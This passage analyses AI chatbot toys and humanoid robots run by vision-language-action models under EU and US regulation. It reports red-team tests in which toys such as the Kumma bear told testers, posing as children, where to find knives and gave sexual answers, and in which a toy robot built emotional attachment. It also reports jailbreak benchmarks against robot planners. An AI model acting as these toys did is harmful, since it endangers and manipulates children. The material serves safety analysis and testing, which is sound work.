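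Mattel's Hello Barbie already sent children's words to a server in 2015, but the server picked each answer from thousands of lines that writers had prepared. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) contrasts that doll with toys whose chatbots compose a new answer every time. Mattel's staff could read all of Barbie's lines before the doll went on sale, but nobody can read everything a language model might say in advance.

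### What the testers heard

*Trouble in Toyland* is the annual toy report of the US PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group. For the 2025 edition, its researchers bought four AI toys, one of which could not stay connected to the internet. They asked the other three where to find dangerous household objects, and raised sex, drugs and violence both in short exchanges and in conversations of ten minutes to an hour. They set the age to five on the two toys that had an age setting.

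| Toy | Dangerous objects | Adult topics, short exchange | Adult topics, long conversation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok, a plush rocket from Curio | Mostly refused, but suggested where to find plastic bags | Changed the subject | Refused to discuss weapons |
| Miko 3, a small robot with a screen | Suggested where to find plastic bags and matches | Usually referred the child to an adult | Remembered too little for a long conversation |
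| Kumma, a teddy bear from FoloToy | Suggested where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags | Gave some information, then changed the subject | Gave detailed sexual answers |

Kumma gave the sexual answers while running its default model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. When a researcher mentioned "kink", the bear explained the word, asked what the researcher would enjoy, and brought up sexual practices the researcher hadn't mentioned. Customers could switch Kumma to other models. With one from the French company Mistral, it gave four steps for lighting a match and warned that matches are for grown-ups. Curio also lists OpenAI among the companies that may receive a child's data, yet its rocket mostly refused. The toy maker's own instructions and filters therefore seem to matter at least as much as the choice of model.

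OpenAI suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025). FoloToy stopped selling its AI toys, spent a week on a safety audit and then resumed sales. Must Share News' *S'pore firm's AI teddy back on shelves after suspension* reports that by then FoloToy's website named Coze, a chatbot service from the Chinese company ByteDance. At about the same time, Futurism found OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1 among the options in the teddy bear's web portal. OpenAI later told PIRG that FoloToy's access was still revoked. Nobody outside the two companies knows which model the bear was using.

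Other toys had similar problems. In December 2025 PIRG reported that the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, a toy for children aged three and up, gave sexual answers, and Alilo promised a rigorous review. PIRG tested seven toys for its 2026 report (Daily Voice, 2026, *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests*). The bunny failed again, and a stuffed panda from GoLabs listed ten places to look for knives and explained how to light a match. Kumma had improved and cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones. In January 2026 Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, found that more than a quarter of AI toys' answers were unsuitable for children (Carley, 2026, *Child advocacy groups urge major retailers to stop AI toy sales*).

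PIRG's testers were adults who deliberately tried to provoke failures, and PIRG concedes that a child is unlikely to ask about kink. The toys also gave different answers to the same question on different occasions. The tests show that these failures happen and recur across products, but they don't measure how often children would encounter them.

### Is a bad answer a malfunction?

A toy's chatbot is there to entertain, so the AI Act treats it as a safety component only if its failure or malfunctioning endangers people. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a music recommender in a toy does not meet this test. The guidelines also count harm to mental health, which matters more for a chatbot than for most of the machines discussed so far.

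A toy maker could argue that nothing failed. When the researcher asked Kumma where to find knives, the bear correctly suggested a kitchen drawer and advised asking an adult for help. To get hurt, a child would still have to understand the answer, find the drawer unlocked and be alone in the kitchen. The music recommender could also play a song with explicit lyrics to a four-year-old, yet the Commission doesn't think its malfunction would endanger health. The Commission's example of mental harm is trauma that significantly affects a person's ability to perform ordinary tasks, which one conversation with sexual answers may not cause.

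The case for calling it a malfunction starts from the Commission's broad idea of failure, which includes incorrect outputs. Whether an output is correct depends on the product. A list of places to find knives is a wrong answer from a toy for three-year-olds, even if the list is accurate. Toy makers install filters to prevent such answers, and filters that stop working after ten minutes have failed in the ordinary sense. The draft also defines endangerment as an increase in hazard, so the answer can endanger a child who never reaches the knife drawer. The recommender is a poor comparison if its maker can screen the songs in advance.

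The Commission excludes failures that are only theoretical, but even a rare failure is likely to happen when many toys are in use. Suppose a company has sold 100,000 bears, and each gives four answers a minute for 20 minutes a day. Together they give 8 million answers a day. If one in a million helps a child get at something dangerous, that happens eight times a day. This is 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ dangerous answers per hour of conversation, or 24 times the upper limit for SIL 1. Most of those answers would not hurt anybody, so the injury rate would be much lower, but no toy standard sets a target for either rate.

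The argument for a malfunction seems stronger to me when the toy's answers concern knives and matches. For sexual answers, it depends on evidence of lasting harm, which is still thin. It fails for a toy designed to make children attached to it. When asked, the Miko 3 robot told a researcher that it "would feel very sad" if they left. It also rewards daily use with virtual gems. Common Sense Media (2026) concludes that AI toys create emotional attachment by design. If the maker intended this, the toy has not malfunctioned, even if the attachment is bad for the child. The AI Act bans systems that exploit children's age to distort their behaviour, but only if significant harm is at least reasonably likely.

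The new exclusion in Article 6(1a) for functions such as convenience may not help toy makers much either, because its list does not mention play or companionship. If a maker adds an AI filter to block dangerous answers, the filter is itself a safety component, whatever the status of the chatbot, because its purpose is to reduce a danger to children. Leaving the filter out means one fewer component that is plainly a safety component, but the consequence test still applies to the chatbot.

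### When a notified body must examine the toy

Regulation (EU) 2025/2509, the Toy Safety Regulation, entered into force on 1 January 2026, but most of it will apply only from 1 August 2030 (Baker McKenzie, 2026). Until then, toys must comply with a 2009 directive. Under both laws, a maker can avoid assessment by a notified body by following harmonised standards that cover every relevant requirement.

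The established European toy standards cover hazards such as small parts, flammability and chemicals, and were not written for a toy that can discuss any subject. From 2030, the manufacturer's safety assessment must also consider, "where appropriate", whether a digital toy endangers children's mental health, according to the European Parliament's *Toy safety*. A maker who identifies such a risk in a chatbot will need a notified body to assess the toy unless the standards bodies have produced a suitable standard by then. But the maker makes the first judgement about whether the risk is relevant, and a maker who decides it isn't could follow the existing standards and assess only the physical toy.

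In the European Commission's view, the choice of route does not change a product's class. A chatbot that is a safety component is therefore a high-risk AI system under either route, and its maker must meet the AI Act's requirements from 2 August 2028.

For the next two years the AI Act's requirements will apply alongside the old toy directive. A maker selling under the directive would have a weak argument that a self-assessed bear is outside the high-risk class. The Commission's argument about toys does rely on a recital in the new regulation, but that recital describes how the AI Act itself works, and the directive offers the same two routes. The duty to consider mental health, however, comes from the new regulation.

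Bureau Veritas, a testing company, notes that toys put on the market under the old rules before August 2030 can stay on sale indefinitely. This is sensible for wooden blocks, which stay the same in storage, but a chatbot bear sold in 2029 could be running a different model in 2031. FoloToy changed Kumma's model remotely within about two weeks of PIRG's report. If a notified body had approved Kumma with GPT-4o, its tests would have been little evidence of how Kumma behaves with Coze. The AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification to a high-risk system, and replacing the model would probably qualify.

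### Who answers for the model

The AI Act puts most of its duties on the provider of a high-risk system. Under Article 25(3), when a safety component is part of a toy or another Section A product, the provider is the manufacturer that sells the product under its own name. The bear's maker would therefore have to manage the chatbot's risks, document how it works and show that its training data were suitable, even though another company trained the model and keeps the data private.

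Under Article 25(1), an importer, distributor or business user becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on sale, or substantially modifies one that remains high-risk afterwards. It also becomes the provider if it changes the purpose of an ordinary system, including a general-purpose one, in a way that makes the system high-risk. An importer might do this by selling a desk gadget with a chatbot for adults as a toy for toddlers.

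The company that first sold the system then stops being the provider of that system, but it has to help the new provider. The 2024 text required it to share necessary information and give reasonable technical access. The European Parliament and Council spelled out what this includes in the 2026 Omnibus.

| What the original provider owes | What this could mean for the bear |
| --- | --- |
| Technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance | An account of how its developers trained and tested the chatbot |
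| Known limitations and failure modes | A warning that its safeguards weaken in long conversations |
| Targeted technical access, including for testing and validation | A way to put thousands of children's questions to the exact version in the toy |

The second item would have been useful to FoloToy. In August 2025, three months before PIRG published Kumma's answers, OpenAI publicly acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows longer.

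These duties concern AI systems that another company repurposes. Many toy makers instead buy access to a model and build the chatbot themselves, which makes them providers of a new system from the start. For high-risk systems, Article 25(4) requires the provider and any supplier whose model, tools or components it uses to have a written agreement. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The Omnibus added AI models to this provision by name.

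Suppliers of free, open-source components do not need such an agreement unless the component is a general-purpose model. A company that publishes a model for anyone to download may never learn that a toy maker has used it, and the law does not specify how the two would make an agreement.

A supplier may know little about even its paying customers. *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*, by Landymore, describes tests that PIRG published in March 2026. When PIRG signed up for developer access, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card. Only Anthropic asked what the testers planned to build and whether it was for minors. PIRG then built a simulated teddy bear on three of the platforms, in less than 15 minutes each. Standard terms of service might qualify as a written agreement, but only if they specify the help that a toy maker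 needs.

### Suppliers that rule out high-risk uses

An original provider doesn't owe the help described in Article 25(2) if it has "clearly specified" that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A developer can't prepare its chatbot for every regulated product a customer might think of, so it should be able to refuse. The refusal ought to keep the system out of toys, because a toy maker without documents or test access would struggle to pass an assessment.

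That depends on someone enforcing the refusal. Landymore reports that Google forbids developers to use its models in products for minors, but PIRG found at least five toys that purportedly ran on Google's Gemini. OpenAI allows toys and makes developers responsible for keeping minors safe. If the same policies applied to finished chatbots, a supplier that banned toys but missed the violations might not have to give toy makers anything, while one that allowed toys would have to give them documents, warnings and test access. The exemption doesn't require suppliers to check whether their customers obey.

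The European Commission's draft guidelines limit how far a supplier can rely on its terms. They treat high-risk uses as part of a general-purpose system's purpose unless the provider consistently excludes them, particularly if those uses are feasible and foreseeable.

| The supplier's public position | Status of its system under the draft | Help owed if another company takes over as provider |
| --- | --- | --- |
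| Excludes high-risk uses clearly and everywhere | Not high-risk on this ground | None under Article 25(2) |
| Excludes them in its terms but promotes them elsewhere | High-risk | Probably full help, because the exclusion is not clear |
| Presents the system as useful for anything | High-risk | Full help |

In the last two rows, the supplier starts with a provider's full duties, and another company takes them over by rebranding the system or substantially modifying it. The draft does not discuss a supplier that excludes toys in all its materials but knows that toy makers ignore the exclusion. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which could address this case.

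The exemption also applies only to Article 25(2). Model suppliers have no similar exemption from the written agreement required by Article 25(4), though a supplier is unlikely to have agreed to help a customer that is breaking its terms. In practice, the toy maker would lack what it needs to comply and could not lawfully sell the toy as a high-risk product.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive separately governs compensation for a child injured by a product that goes on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, covers medically recognised psychological harm, and allows claims against the maker of a defective component as well as the maker of the finished product. A model supplier that doesn't have to give a toy maker any documents could therefore still face a claim from the child's family.

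### A pause in California

California has taken a simpler approach. In August 2026, its Senate Bill 867 would have kept toys with companion chatbots off the market until 2031, and it defined a toy as a product for play by children under 18, according to *Banning AI Toys for Four Years Won't Make Kids Safer* (Hinduja, 2026). *When a toy becomes a friend* (Belsky, 2026) reports that the state's new law will pause sales to children under 16. A ban on the whole category avoids the European argument over malfunctions and also covers toys designed to encourage attachment, but it treats carefully filtered toys the same as unfiltered ones.

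Federal action has not gone as far. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered OpenAI and six other companies to report how their chatbots may affect children and teenagers. The GUARD Act, a bipartisan Senate bill introduced the following month, would ban companion chatbots for minors. In March 2026, a group of senators wrote to the FTC about how companies market AI toys and handle children's data (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). The Consumer Product Safety Commission, which polices toy safety, cannot automatically order recalls. Murray and colleagues note that nearly all recalls are voluntary.

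Hinduja, who studies how young people use technology, objects that under a four-year ban researchers would know as little in 2031 as they do now. He argues that public scrutiny works better, citing the Kumma bear. PIRG's 2026 tests support him on Kumma. But Alilo also faced bad publicity and promised a review, and its bunny failed again a year later, so publicity seems too unreliable to replace a check before sale.

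On 23 November 2026 more than 155 child safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to suspend sales of AI toys until independent tests show that they are safe. Both companies replied with general statements about safety and compliance. The coalition had found more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's American site. Many listings promoted the toys for children as young as three but gave an age setting of 16 to 18. If California's regulators go by that setting, those toys could stay on sale. Under the EU's test of intended purpose, the advertising also counts.

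## A robot run by one general-purpose model

The chatbot in a toy bear can only produce words, but companies now train similar models to produce movements. On 30 July 2026 Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, released Gemini Robotics 2, which can control a whole humanoid robot. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a demonstration on Apollo 2, a humanoid from the American company Apptronik. Somebody asked the robot to put a watering can into a green bin on the bottom shelf. It walked to a table, picked up the can, carried it a few steps to the shelves and put it in the bin.

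Gemini Robotics 2 is a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and an instruction into motor commands. It works with Gemini Robotics ER 2, a planner that talks to people, breaks a job into steps, passes each step to the VLA and tracks progress. A smaller VLA, On-Device 2, runs on the robot without an internet connection.

### From camera image to motor command

The model card for the smaller VLA, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), lists the model's inputs as text, images and numbers describing the robot's position, and its output as numbers representing the robot's actions. The card does not explain every step in between, but openly published VLAs work roughly as follows.

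The software cuts each camera image into small squares and converts each square into a list of numbers. It also converts each word of the instruction and the readings from the robot's joints into lists of numbers. The network then passes all these lists through dozens of layers. In each layer, every list changes according to the others, so information from the squares that show the watering can's handle combines with information from the words "watering can" and the current angle of the elbow.

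The last step turns the result into movement. OpenVLA, an open model from 2024 with about 7 billion weights, controls seven quantities: three for the hand's position, three for its rotation and one for the gripper. It divides the range of each into 256 steps. If the hand can move up to 5 centimetres either way at a time, one step is about 0.4 millimetres. The model then chooses a movement much as it would choose the next word in a sentence. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026), a paper on safety filters, traces this method to Google's earlier RT models. Other VLAs generate a stretch of smooth motion at once.

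The robot then moves, the cameras take new images and the cycle starts again. If a model produces half a second of motion before it uses a new image, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.8 metres in that time.

### No part of the model is the person detector

The camera network in the robot cell only reported whether a person was near, so an engineer could count its misses. A vision-language-action (VLA) model has no separate output for this. If the arm keeps moving when a colleague reaches into its path, the test shows only that it kept moving. The model may have failed to detect the hand, misjudged its position, or followed the instruction regardless of the hand. Researchers can sometimes find a pattern inside a network that tracks whether a person is in view, but that doesn't prove the robot's movements depend on it.

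In a vision-language-action (VLA) model, all the weights help to carry out every function. If the function that slows the robot near people has to meet performance level d (PL d), so does the entire model, including its ability to tie knots.

Google DeepMind's division of labour between models helps a little. According to Parada, the planner can detect people nearby and stop the robot safely if somebody comes too close. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes the robot halting when a person is near and resuming when the area is clear. Resuming is a safety decision too, since restarting too early is as dangerous as never stopping. But the planner also interprets instructions, holds conversations and schedules the work, so the division only moves person detection from one general model to another. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, written for the earlier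 version 1.5, states that stopping for people "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a new task, makes the problem worse. Parada reports that developers can adapt On-Device 2 to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. If every example shows an arm packing boxes with nobody nearby, training adjusts the weights to reproduce steady, uninterrupted packing, and no example penalises the model for losing its tendency to slow down near a person's hand. The developer would test the packing, which improved, but might not check whether the robot still slows down.

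This has happened with language models. In 2023 Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on an ordinary set of harmless instructions. It then complied with nearly one in three harmful requests, up from about one in twenty before. I expect the same weakness in VLAs, which developers often build from language models, but we can't infer its size for movements from a study of chat answers.

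Updates meant only to make a robot more useful can also affect safety. Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5 on 10 November 2026, and Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) reports that it completes tasks 20 to 30 percent faster. Some of that may come from less hesitation rather than faster movement. But if an arm like the one in our robot cell moved 25 percent faster and braked just as hard, it would take 0.5 seconds to brake instead of 0.4. The safe distance would grow from 2.51 to 2.91 metres, so a scanner still set to 2.51 metres would trigger too late.

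Developers can separate some functions inside a model by freezing the shared layers, attaching one small output network for movement and another for detecting people, and retraining only the first. The detector then gives the same outputs as before for the same input, so an assessor can reuse the earlier tests. However, the robot learns new tasks less well because most of the model's weights are fixed. Both output networks also still depend on the shared layers. If those layers fail to register a worker in a grey raincoat, the detector misses the worker and the movement network receives no signal to slow down.

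### A voice assistant that cannot reach the brakes

A car's voice assistant may run on a model as large as a robot's and still need no integrity level. If it can only choose music, its worst failure is playing the wrong song. Engineers can grade it QM (quality management) without studying its weights, because they know everything it can do.

That is true only if the assistant has no indirect route to the brakes. ISO 26262 requires "freedom from interference", meaning that a fault in a lower-graded part must not cause a higher-graded part to fail. The assistant could interfere by using so much processor time that the braking software runs late, overwriting memory that the braking software needs, or flooding the car's internal network with messages. Carmakers prevent this with separate chips, protected memory, reserved processor time, and a gateway that passes only listed messages from the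 entertainment system. Without this separation, the assistant would need the brakes' grade, which may be ASIL D, just as the boiler's controller would need the guard's grade if the two shared a chip.

Carmakers have a commercial reason to give their assistants more functions. When Tesla added the chatbot Grok to its cars in July 2025, Grok could not issue commands to the car. An update that December let it add and change navigation destinations. Changing the destination was harmless when a person did the driving, but if the car is steering itself, a new destination changes where it turns.

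| What the assistant can do | What a wrong command could cause | Where the protection has to be |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change the song | Annoyance | None needed beyond separation |
| Turn off the windscreen heating | A fogged windscreen in winter | Climate controller that keeps the glass clear |
| Close a window | A child trapped by the neck | Window motor that reverses when it meets resistance |
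| Switch off the headlights | A dark car on an unlit road | Light controller that refuses while the car is moving at night |
| Change the destination of a car that steers itself | A sudden late turn | Driving software that checks every manoeuvre itself |

The assistant can stay at QM in every row, because the part that receives the command checks it. Engineers analyse each command once, assuming the assistant will send it at the worst possible moment.

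This gets harder as the list grows, because some commands are dangerous only in combination. Recirculating the cabin air or turning off the windscreen heating may be acceptable alone, but doing both on a cold, wet night can fog the glass. Ten on-off commands have 1,024 combinations, and thirty have more than a billion.

A VLA goes beyond the last item on this list because it commands movements directly, and a motor that receives "turn the wrist 12 degrees" can't check whether the hand is holding a sponge or a pan of hot oil. The rule on interference doesn't help within the model either. Engineers satisfy it by keeping memory, processor time and messages separate, whereas a VLA's functions share the same weights by design.

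### When switching off is dangerous

The boiler becomes safe when its gas valve closes, and a fixed robot arm becomes safe when its brakes lock. But a humanoid on two legs falls over if it loses power.

Take an invented robot 1.7 metres tall, weighing 75 kilograms, with its weight spread evenly along its height. If its joints stiffen and it topples like a post, the top of its head reaches the floor at

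√(3 × 9.81 × 1.7) ≈ 7.1 metres per second

or about 25 kilometres per hour. Starting from a lean of 5 degrees, the fall takes about 1.2 seconds. Anyone within 1.7 metres could be underneath. A real robot would buckle at the knees and land less hard, but an emergency stop that cuts the power would still drop it on the person it was meant to protect.

The robot therefore has to stop under control, for example by kneeling, before its power goes off. Its joint sensors, battery and balance software must keep working until it is down, so they become part of the safety function and must meet its integrity level. The safe distance also grows. Suppose the robot walks at 1 metre per second, takes 0.2 seconds to react and 2 seconds to kneel, and moves forward half a metre while kneeling. A person covers 3.52 metres in those 2.2 seconds. With the robot's 0.7 metres and the same 0.95 metres for an outstretched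 hand and measurement error, the safe distance is 5.17 metres, about twice that for the arm. That is too far for a factory that wants humanoids to work beside people.

If the VLA did all the balancing, a safeguard that had detected a dangerous movement by the VLA would still need it to make the robot kneel safely. A separate balance controller lets the safeguard ignore the VLA from that moment on. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* describes the model as balancing the robot's centre of gravity while it steps, squats and bends. The model card for On-Device 2 recommends leaving balance and force control to separate low-level controllers, and puts whole-body control outside that model's scope.

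### The unfinished standard

No published ISO standard covers this problem in factories. BSI, the British standards body, lists a proposal for one that explains the gap. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes machines that must balance actively. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but not the risks of a robot moving around, and ISO 13482, for robots that assist people, does not cover industrial settings.

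The new standard, ISO 25785-1, is for industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". ISO lists it as a committee draft at stage 30.20, so the committee has begun consulting its members, but all the national standards bodies have yet to vote on it. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by Novanta, a parts supplier that belongs to the working group, says development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would mean publication around mid-2028. A European version, prEN ISO 25785-1, has been under way since January 2026, according to the German standards body DIN.

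The scope is limited to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it will not cover a humanoid in a home, a shop or a hospital ward. It also leaves out robots whose speed and direction are controlled solely by an operator. The committee will separately develop Part 2, which will deal with installing the robots for particular jobs. Novanta reports that the group wants to define safety outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them. This is sensible while designs change so fast, but it may leave an assessor with a safety target for a VLA and no agreed way to test whether the model meets it.

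A draft Chinese government plan calls for at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by 2028, including standards on testing and safety governance (Xinhua, *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots*, 2026). The country had developed more than 400 humanoid robot models by July and wants the capacity to deploy 10,000 units by the end of 2026, well before most of those standards are due. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies from 2021 to 2025 and found that safety standards lagged behind the technology.

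EU law applies whether or not the standard is finished. A VLA that moves a 75-kilogram robot among people is a safety component under the AI Act. Like a camera built into a robot arm, it is probably high-risk only if a notified body must examine it, which depends on whether it both counts as self-evolving and ensures a safety function. A maker that labels the stopping feature "not safety-rated" weakens the argument that the system ensures a safety function, and so may avoid the examination. Ahmadi and Haas, lawyers at Taylor Wessing, advise manufacturers to classify borderline systems early, particularly those between assistance and safety-critical control.

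### Successful and unsafe

Developers usually report how often a robot completes its task. Google DeepMind, Apptronik and Mercedes-Benz tested Apollo 2 on car production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. The robot picked loose metal brackets out of bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed, succeeding 96 percent of the time. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that the company did not publish the number of attempts or the length of the task. Forty-eight successes in 50 attempts and 4,800 in 5,000 are both 96 percent, but the second is much stronger evidence of reliability. The success rate also doesn't measure what the robot bumped into along the way.

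*SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) measures that in simulation. It takes two existing sets of tasks, one on tabletops and one in kitchens, and adds safety rules that must hold throughout each attempt. For example, the robot must not press too hard, disturb objects that are not part of the task, destabilise what it is holding or collide with itself. The rules are written in signal temporal logic, a mathematical language for conditions over time, which also gives the margin by which an attempt kept or broke a rule. If the limit is 50 newtons and the highest force is 62, the margin is minus 12.

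The evaluation covered 27 combinations of model and task set. Fifteen tabletop models succeeded in more than 90 percent of attempts but broke a safety rule in 18 to 28 percent. Even if every failed attempt was unsafe, at least 8 attempts in 100 must have been both successful and unsafe. In the kitchens, 38 to 56 percent of successful attempts broke at least one rule. The violations were knocks and excessive force in a simulator, so they do not translate into injuries per hour, but they show that the success rate is a poor guide to safety.

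*ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) also found that unsafe successes remain common. It records how long the robot is exposed to a risk as well as whether it causes harm, so a hand that passes a centimetre from a glass without touching it does not count as safe behaviour. Changes to the layout of the scene and the camera images harmed safety far more than ordinary changes to the wording of the instruction. An assessor can therefore infer little about a robot's safety in one factory hall from tests in another, even if the workers give identical instructions.

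Deliberate misuse needs different tests. Google DeepMind published ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a set of several hundred dangerous instructions disguised as normal requests, alongside Gemini Robotics 2.5. According to 凤凰网, the general model Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5 percent of them and the ER 2 planner 82 percent. 凤凰网 stresses that the higher figure is not a result for Gemini Robotics 2.5. If the set had 400 prompts, 99.5 percent would mean that two got through, and the true failure rate could be three times higher by chance alone. The 0.5 percent is also not a probability of failure on demand, because an attacker who finds one working prompt can use it every time, whereas a gas flame does not go out in whichever way its guard handles worst.

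### A safety layer around the model

The card for On-Device 2 recommends several layers of protection: a planner that checks whether an action makes sense, low-level controllers that avoid collisions and keep the robot balanced, and functional safety mechanisms specific to the hardware. Google DeepMind compares its layers to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places.

Many researchers build the collision layer with a control barrier function, a formula that is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the limit. Suppose a robot hand must stay at least 5 centimetres from a vase. The function is the distance to the vase minus 0.05 metres, and a rule limits the speed towards the vase to twice that value per second. The hand may approach at up to 0.5 metres per second when it is 30 centimetres away, at up to 0.1 when it is 10 centimetres away, and not at all at 5 centimetres.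 If the VLA commands 0.4 metres per second towards the vase at a distance of 10 centimetres, the layer cuts that to 0.1. It does not change sideways movement, so the robot can usually still do its job.

*VLSA* (2025) adds such a layer, called AEGIS, to existing VLAs without retraining them. On simulated tasks with obstacles, its developers reported a 59 percent improvement in obstacle avoidance. Task success also rose by 17 percent, probably because an arm that hits something often fails at its task.

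The mathematics guarantees safety only if the layer has the vase's correct position. *VLSA* lists getting exact positions from raw camera images as one of the main difficulties. If the vision software places the vase 10 centimetres too far away, the hand hits it at 0.1 metres per second, even though every step of the calculation is correct. *Your Model Already Knows* guides its filter with the VLA's own attention, the internal pattern that shows which parts of an image influence the output most. This avoids adding another vision system, but the filter may miss what the VLA misses, as the flame guard did when it shared the controller's sensor.

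Some dangers don't depend on distance, such as holding a cup of coffee over a laptop. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, describes RoboGuard, which uses a language model to translate plain-language safety rules into formal conditions that the robot's plan must satisfy. The survey places it in a slow reasoning loop, above a much faster loop of barrier functions and force limits. In 2025, RoboGuard's developers tested it on robots that take their plans from a language model, using prompts designed to make the model break its rules. RoboGuard reduced the share of unsafe plans that the robots carried out from 92 percent to under 2.5 percent.

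That is a reduction by a factor of about 37, which is within the SIL 1 range. RoboGuard does not qualify for SIL 1, because its developers chose the attacks and it itself depends on a learned component. But the result is strong evidence that an outer layer is worth having.

Limits on the robot's own body are the easiest to certify. Joint sensors measure speed and force directly, so a conventional device can enforce a limit without recognising anything. A scanner that stops the robot when anything enters an area is also conventional, and a kneeling routine on a separate controller could be too. With these in place, engineers can assume that the VLA will make the worst movement the limits allow, as they assumed for the boiler's controller. This works well in a fenced hall, but a robot that helps a frail person out of bed has to touch them, and no scanner can tell a good grip from a bad one.

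### Restricting what the robot may do

In the car, the gateway blocks any command that is not on its list, whatever the assistant outputs. Google's planner has a similar restriction, because it can call only the tools that developers declare, such as a VLA or a navigation program. If none of those tools can open a door, the planner can't open one through a tool call. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark, by contrast, measures whether the planner refuses unsafe tool calls. A refusal comes from a learned component, which can fail on an unusual input, so a safety analysis should not count it as a restriction.

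Restrictions are weaker once the planner has handed over to the VLA, because almost anything a robot does with its hands uses the same permission to move them. The designer can still limit how the hands move, for example by capping their speed. Standards for industrial robots set a limit of 0.25 metres per second when somebody stands near an arm to program it. A collision at that speed has 1/36 of the energy of one at 1.5 metres per second. A lower speed doesn't remove the danger from a knife or a hot pan, so the operator also has to restrict which objects are within reach.

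A limit on hand speed does not reduce the danger of a fall either. Our 75-kilogram humanoid would release about 625 joules in a fall, while a 5-kilogram arm moving at 250 millimetres per second has 0.16 joules of kinetic energy. Slow robots are also less useful, and Parada concedes that Google DeepMind's robots need to move faster. A maker under pressure from customers will probably raise a speed limit long before it changes anything else, so routine updates must not be able to change the limit.

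### Grading the whole robot

If nobody can find the person detector inside the model, an assessor could give the whole robot one grade. This avoids the argument about components and matches what people near the robot care about. But the robot would need the grade of its most dangerous job. If a humanoid that sorts brackets also started carrying boiling water, everything its model does, including sorting brackets, would have to meet the grade for carrying boiling water.

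Testing would also take too long, because the three million hours needed to demonstrate PL d would have to start over with each new set of weights. Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5 103 days after Gemini Robotics 2. To finish the test in that time, a manufacturer would have to run about 1,200 robots day and night, with people close enough to be at risk.

A single grade also doesn't show which part to fix. If a humanoid falls on somebody, the maker needs to know whether the balance controller, the battery or the VLA caused it, and a target for the whole robot doesn't set a failure budget for any of them. Whole-robot targets seem more useful to me as a check on the total than as a replacement for analyzing the parts.

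### A safety case for the whole system

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, applies the method to vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision.

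The top claim for a bracket-sorting humanoid might be that it will not seriously injure anyone in one particular hall. The maker would support it with narrower claims that nobody can be within falling distance while the robot stands, that the joints cannot exceed a set force, and that the robot can kneel even if the VLA fails. Each needs its own evidence, such as scanner certificates, measured forces and a few thousand test stops. The maker might also claim that the VLA rarely drops a bracket, and could support this with ordinary trials because nobody's safety depends on it.

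This suits a VLA better than component grading does, because the argument can rely little on the model and heavily on the parts around it. The maker also has to write down assumptions that would otherwise go unstated, for example that visitors never enter the hall. But every case is different, so assessors can't apply a checklist and need enough expertise to find the gap in an argument whose author wanted it to be true.

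In 2006 a British military patrol aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had been completed the year before. An official review concluded in 2009 that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the fire hazard they should have found. A company with a video of its humanoid robot placing 10,000 brackets perfectly may be tempted to make the same assumption about the robot.

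Each change to a learned system makes its safety case out of date, so the maker has to state in advance which evidence each kind of change invalidates.

| Change | Evidence that still holds | Evidence to collect again |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning the VLA for a new bracket | Force limits, scanner tests, kneeling on the separate controller | Every test of the VLA's behaviour, including on the old brackets |
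| Raising the joint speed limit | Scanner's ability to detect people | Stopping distances, collision forces, kneeling, falls |
| Moving to another hall | Force limits, kneeling on a similar floor | Scanner positions, escape routes, VLA tests under the new lighting |
| Letting the VLA do the balancing | Scanner's ability to detect people | Almost everything else |

The maker can fill in the first row only if the model's supplier discloses when the weights change and what the developers trained them on. Otherwise, a supplier that updates a model on its own servers could invalidate the case without anyone in the hall knowing. Google DeepMind warns that it has not tested its models on every make of robot and leaves their safe use to the customer. A robot maker that relies on such a model would do well to keep a fixed copy on the robot and require the right to test each new version before it replaces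 the old one.
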